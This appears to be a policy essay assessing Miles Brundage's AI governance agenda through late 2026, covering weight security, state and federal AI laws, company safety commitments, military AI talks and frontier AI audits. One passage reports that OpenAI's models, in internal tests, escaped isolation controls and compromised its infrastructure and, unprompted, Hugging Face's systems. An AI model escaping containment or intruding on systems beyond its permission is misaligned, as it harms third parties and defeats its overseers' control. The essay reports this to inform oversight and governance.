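Brundage had only recently concluded that security should be the top priority. He argues that a government can't govern AI if it can't control where the weights go. A regulator can order a company to screen its customers, make its model refuse requests for help with biological weapons, or withdraw a model that misbehaves. These orders work because the model runs on the company's computers. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, train it to stop refusing, and ignore the regulator. Brundage therefore calls for a large public-private partnership to build secure chips and datacentres.

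Brundage adds "It's that simple", which slightly overstates the case. A thief needs many advanced chips to run a frontier model on a large scale, and governments can restrict chip sales. Rules on how law-abiding companies train and test their models also remain useful after a theft. But those rules would no longer cover everyone who has the model, and one uncontrolled copy may be enough for some harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

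Timing is a bigger difficulty. RAND, an American research institute, concluded in a 2024 report on protecting weights that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investment "starting today". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 is needed to stop the most capable states. Reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Five years from Brundage's post is the end of 2029, two years after the date he later gave for AI that is superhuman in most respects.

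A long lead time is a reason to start at once, but also to doubt that the work will finish in time. *The Game Board has been Flipped* concludes that people should heavily discount plans that depend on extreme security if such security is five or more years away, and should assume that China will be able to steal American models.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, a month after Brundage's post, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, so China did not need to steal a reasoning model. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, describes R1 as the first model to match OpenAI's o1 publicly. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. If nobody can govern a technology once its weights are outside its developer's control, nobody could govern AI at R1's level after that release.

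Brundage accepted much of this in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (February 2025). He argued that superhuman AI requires only computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. In his years at OpenAI, other companies had typically matched each advance within months, and usually for much less money because they could build on published research. In his view, the United States had no secret ingredient to protect, so it would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI.

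He still wanted tighter export controls on chips. He thought DeepSeek probably struggled to serve its millions of new users because reasoning models need a lot of computing power. But he expected China to become very capable even in second place, and urged the United States to cooperate with it on measuring dangerous abilities, keeping AI under human control and setting basic rules for military AI.

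This weakens the December argument. If a competitor can build an equivalent model within months and give it away, even perfect security for American weights would preserve control for only those months. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise observes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands is a brittle strategy because one leak defeats it, and that it draws attention away from defences that would work against anybody's model, such as controls on the materials for biological weapons.

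A lead of a few months can still be valuable if a new model is very good at finding software flaws, because its developer can help others fix them before attackers have a comparable model. Security also prevents thieves from getting the best model without paying for it. These are good reasons to protect weights, but they support a narrower claim than Brundage's, which is that governing AI depends on protecting them. By June 2025, Brundage was comparing AI to a liquid because it tends to spread everywhere.

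### Protecting a very large file

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), Brundage answers people who think AI companies can't keep out the most sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes a lot to them, noting that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government and that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz.

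Security also slows a company down, because fewer employees can work with the weights and fewer people see each research problem. No company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none could accept a measure that halved its speed. Companies also could not require security clearances for everyone, because many of their most important researchers were not American citizens.

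Brundage would guard model weights but not most algorithmic ideas, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence. Weights are easier to guard because they are enormous and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Users and most researchers only need to send a model questions and receive answers. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the datacentre's equipment limited an intruder to, say, one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

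Two terabytes also fits on a portable drive, so slow data connections are not enough. Brundage's sketch includes armed guards, a rule that several people must approve any transfer of weights, and repeated break-in attempts by well-funded testers. It also relies on confidential computing, a set of chip features that protect data even while the chip is using it, so that someone with physical access to the machine still can't read the weights. He reports that these features did not yet work for full-sized models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers.

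Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for that research and for free software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. This is the most persuasive part of his case for a public programme, because one company has little reason to fund work that would benefit all its competitors.

Brundage compares weights to the private keys that protect internet commerce, which companies use constantly without handing them out. The comparison fits distillation less well, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, because every useful answer from a model can help somebody imitate it, whereas using a well-designed key reveals nothing about the key. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate this effect, and that an attacker will sometimes still want the original model. He also doesn't want to lock up every model, since he sees large benefits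 in some open ones. A government would therefore have to decide which models are dangerous enough to protect, and he doesn't explain how it should do that.

### Weight security by late 2026

Governments have since taken up the problem, mainly by writing standards. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It directs federal agencies to rapidly develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order sets up a voluntary framework for deploying frontier models securely, as part of a wider policy that includes protecting American intellectual property from theft. Conner's *The Many Open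 Questions* (2026) noted that in mid-October the administration had still not published its AI framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither this law nor the voluntary federal framework amounts to the building programme that Brundage wanted.

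The companies' own commitments have had large gaps. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that monitors AI developers, criticised Anthropic for a late change to its security standard. The standard did not cover insiders who could request access to systems that process weights. There were probably many such insiders, and an outsider who hacked one of them could get in the same way. Anthropic promised that its next standard would protect against theft by states, but left the details for later.

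In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. It also describes a threat from the models themselves, which Brundage's vault was not mainly designed to stop. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A datacentre that holds models like these therefore needs protection from them as well as from foreign spies.

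Brundage's demand for government leadership was still current at the end of 2026. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must stop leaving the security of frontier AI companies to the companies as a private business decision and treat it as a national security responsibility.

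## The demands for the end of 2025 and what came of them

Brundage named four things that had to happen by the end of 2025, and none of them did. The United States did more in 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements with the companies.

| Demand | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive US regulation | No federal law; California and New York had signed laws that were not yet in force | No federal law; three serious proposals in Congress; a third state law, in Illinois |
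| Far more AI expertise in government | The government had renamed its AI Safety Institute and played down safety | Voluntary federal testing of new models |
| Much better safety culture at companies | Companies wrote their own policies, and nobody had to check them | Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause; six companies had promised to hire auditors |
| Significant progress on rules for military AI | Talks on autonomous weapons, with no agreement to draft rules | An agreement to draft rules, which may not be binding |

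### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after Brundage's deadline.

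New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's limit is also $1 million per violation, which OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about every five minutes at their July 2026 revenue.

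The RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 in one respect. It sets up an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to tighten some requirements without passing another law. But lawmakers removed the bill's original requirement that large developers retain outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

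Brundage blames industry lobbying for weakening both laws. He complains that a company can satisfy SB 53 by publishing a safety policy "even if it's garbage", and that the RAISE Act adds only that the policy must be detailed. This is slightly unfair to SB 53, which also requires large developers to implement their policies, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. His main point stands, though, because each company decides how demanding its policy is, and neither state requires it to hire an outsider to check that it follows the policy.

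Illinois has since addressed the second problem. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the state's July 2026 law, which also covers the theft of model weights, is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), a day after the date by which Brundage expected AI to be superhuman in most respects.

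### Federal action without a federal law

On 11 December 2025, shortly before Brundage's deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress had not passed such a standard.

The administration grew more worried about AI during 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for the reviews. In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on AI security, then issued a nearly identical one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*,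 2026). Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the timetable set out in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule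 for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the impasse to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation.

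In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three most serious proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The main differences are these:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
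- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would leave testing to independent organisations.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

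The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to reach a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original bill in July 2026, and Trahan, a Democrat, was among the cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not formally backed it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

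Brundage's post does not define "comprehensive AI regulation", so it is hard to say which of these bills would have satisfied him. He has since written, in *The Launch of AVERI*, that government approval before deployment would "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI", so the MONITOR Act is stricter than he would like. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent checks, which is close to what he has proposed.

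### The case that binding rules would have been premature

Dean Ball, who worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, before joining OpenAI, doubts that anyone can yet write good rules for the AI that Brundage has in mind. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he observes that people use "artificial intelligence" for radically different things. Some mean systems that could do all human mental work without help, while others refuse to take the idea of such systems seriously. Ball therefore separates policy for today's language models from policy for those future systems. On his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he guesses that the first of them will appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be very surprised if they came much sooner. He stresses that nobody knows what they will be like, which means that lawmakers writing rules for them in 2025 would have had to guess.

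John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute makes a related argument in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues take a similar view of SB 53 in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). They warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and that acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because it makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

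This camp can find support in the fate of the bipartisan report that a House task force on AI published in December 2024, which Brundage had urged Congress not to forget. In September 2026, according to Duball, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" its principles and proposals. If Johnson is right, a detailed law based on the report might have become outdated just as quickly. But he was explaining why Congress had done nothing, so he had a motive to call the report obsolete.

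Waiting is risky even on Ball's timeline. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, those measures would start at the end of 2028, just before the earliest year in Ball's range. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to delay creating a regulator that could write and revise such rules.

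### Expertise in government

Brundage wanted many more AI engineers and scientists with security clearances in government. He also asked Congress for much more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security and the US AI Safety Institute. Instead, the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. Platformer points out that less than a year later, CAISI was reviewing companies' models before release.

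The June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, gave the leading role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Its director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models". The director is to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent agency. Choosing the NSA makes some sense, because it already employs many people with security clearances. But the order's tests measure only cyber capabilities, and Brundage was also worried about biological weapons and loss of control.

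The order also requires the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. That is a small step towards what Brundage wanted, but the order provides no funding and depends on money Congress has appropriated.

Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, described federal policy in July as a series of deals with no clear standard or predictable process. He argued that the country had no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI and no institution built to do it. This understates the work of CAISI, which was testing models. But the testing was voluntary and CAISI could not block a release, so it fell far short of the capacity Brundage asked for.

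The Bureau of Industry and Security has had more to enforce since 19 November 2026, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Officials now have to know who is using the chips as well as where they are, which makes Brundage's request for funding more pressing.

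### Safety at the companies

A company's safety culture is hard to measure from outside, but some of the public evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors, so the old promise might have achieved little, but without that promise or a law, nothing obliges Anthropic to pause.

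In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true. It attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is worrying because those abilities are improving quickly. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

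Brundage had asked for a culture in which staff warnings about security slow a company down. OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before those models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Duball, the New York Times reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI ignored the concerns and that executives pressed for faster testing.

Anthropic did let an outside group publicly criticise its risk report, which is more openness than SB 53 requires. But companies that can withdraw a promise or overrule their own staff have not made the "dramatic improvements" that Brundage's post called for.

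### Military AI, Europe and Britain

A conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after governments had discussed them at the United Nations for 13 years. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

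This is progress, but it came almost a year after Brundage's deadline, and the text may not be ready until late 2028. It also covers only part of his demand, because "military AI" includes software that recommends targets to human commanders or helps plan operations, and rules on autonomous weapons may not apply to either.

Brundage set no deadline for his remaining hopes outside the United States. He wanted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to be well designed, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare its coverage with that of the California and New York laws. They find that the Code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the state laws fully cover only information security. The Code also partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI, which the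 state laws leave out. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding, and the AI Act scheduled the Commission's power to enforce them to begin in August 2026. Brundage doubts that this arrangement will last, because he thinks American political pressure could weaken enforcement.

The British government ended 2025 without having introduced its promised AI bill.

### Triage

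In early 2026 Brundage concluded that the world had "lost a lot of valuable time in 2025". He now aimed to "80/20" AI policy, which meant averting 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that people would have made if AI had progressed more slowly and governments had started earlier. He was not sure even this was possible.

The percentages are figurative, but they reflect Brundage's actual priorities. He wants to prevent the very worst outcomes: a biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by AI, or a permanent global dictatorship. He expects that the world will probably fail to prevent some of the next-worst disasters, which include an unjust economic transition and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. He also lists precautions that society neglected in 2025, such as committing in advance to buy vaccines and fixing flaws in widely used open-source software.

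Brundage thought the excuse that nothing happens in an election year was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He urged policymakers to pass a federal compromise before the November elections, but they did not. He also suggested that states build on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Illinois did so within months.

### Audits as a substitute

Brundage responded by cofounding AVERI in 2025 to make independent audits of frontier AI companies effective and universal. It plans some pilot projects but does not intend to become a large auditor itself. Brundage argues that audits make sense whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one, because companies should not audit themselves in either case. This argument has helped him find allies among people who reject much of his 2024 programme. Ball advises AVERI and is one of the many coauthors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though a coauthor need not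 endorse everything in it.

In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and practices. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The dates below are its estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasible | Rough cost |
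|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through the interface that customers use | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, internal records and staff | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
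| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. A level 4 audit should be reliable even if the company tries to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

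They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate check of one product can still miss the danger. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so an auditor who had examined only the public versions could have missed the problem.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since several million dollars a year is trivial for companies of this size. Keeping audits current is harder, because the paper concedes that their conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. By that standard, the annual audits in Illinois look too infrequent. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, but extensive monitoring belongs to level 3, which was not yet feasible. By the paper's estimates, even with early investment, level 4 would become available only around the time Brundage expects superhuman AI.

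There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage would concentrate audits on the top few dozen companies at most, and on a narrow set of risks, although he agrees that the 70th most capable company could soon be dangerous too. Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit may hesitate to criticise them, so the paper calls for disclosure of financial ties and research into other ways of paying auditors. AVERI has accepted donations from some current and former employees of frontier companies, though no single donor provides most of its funding. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models.

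Audits have not yet been shown to change what companies do. METR's review is somewhat encouraging, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders would not have learned this without access. But METR could only publish its opinion. An auditor has more influence when a regulator, an insurer or a large customer will act on a bad result, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses.

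The White House accord will be an early test. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors within four weeks, by 31 December 2026, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. When AVERI launched, Brundage warned against "zillions of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines". A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a level 1 audit of a single model.
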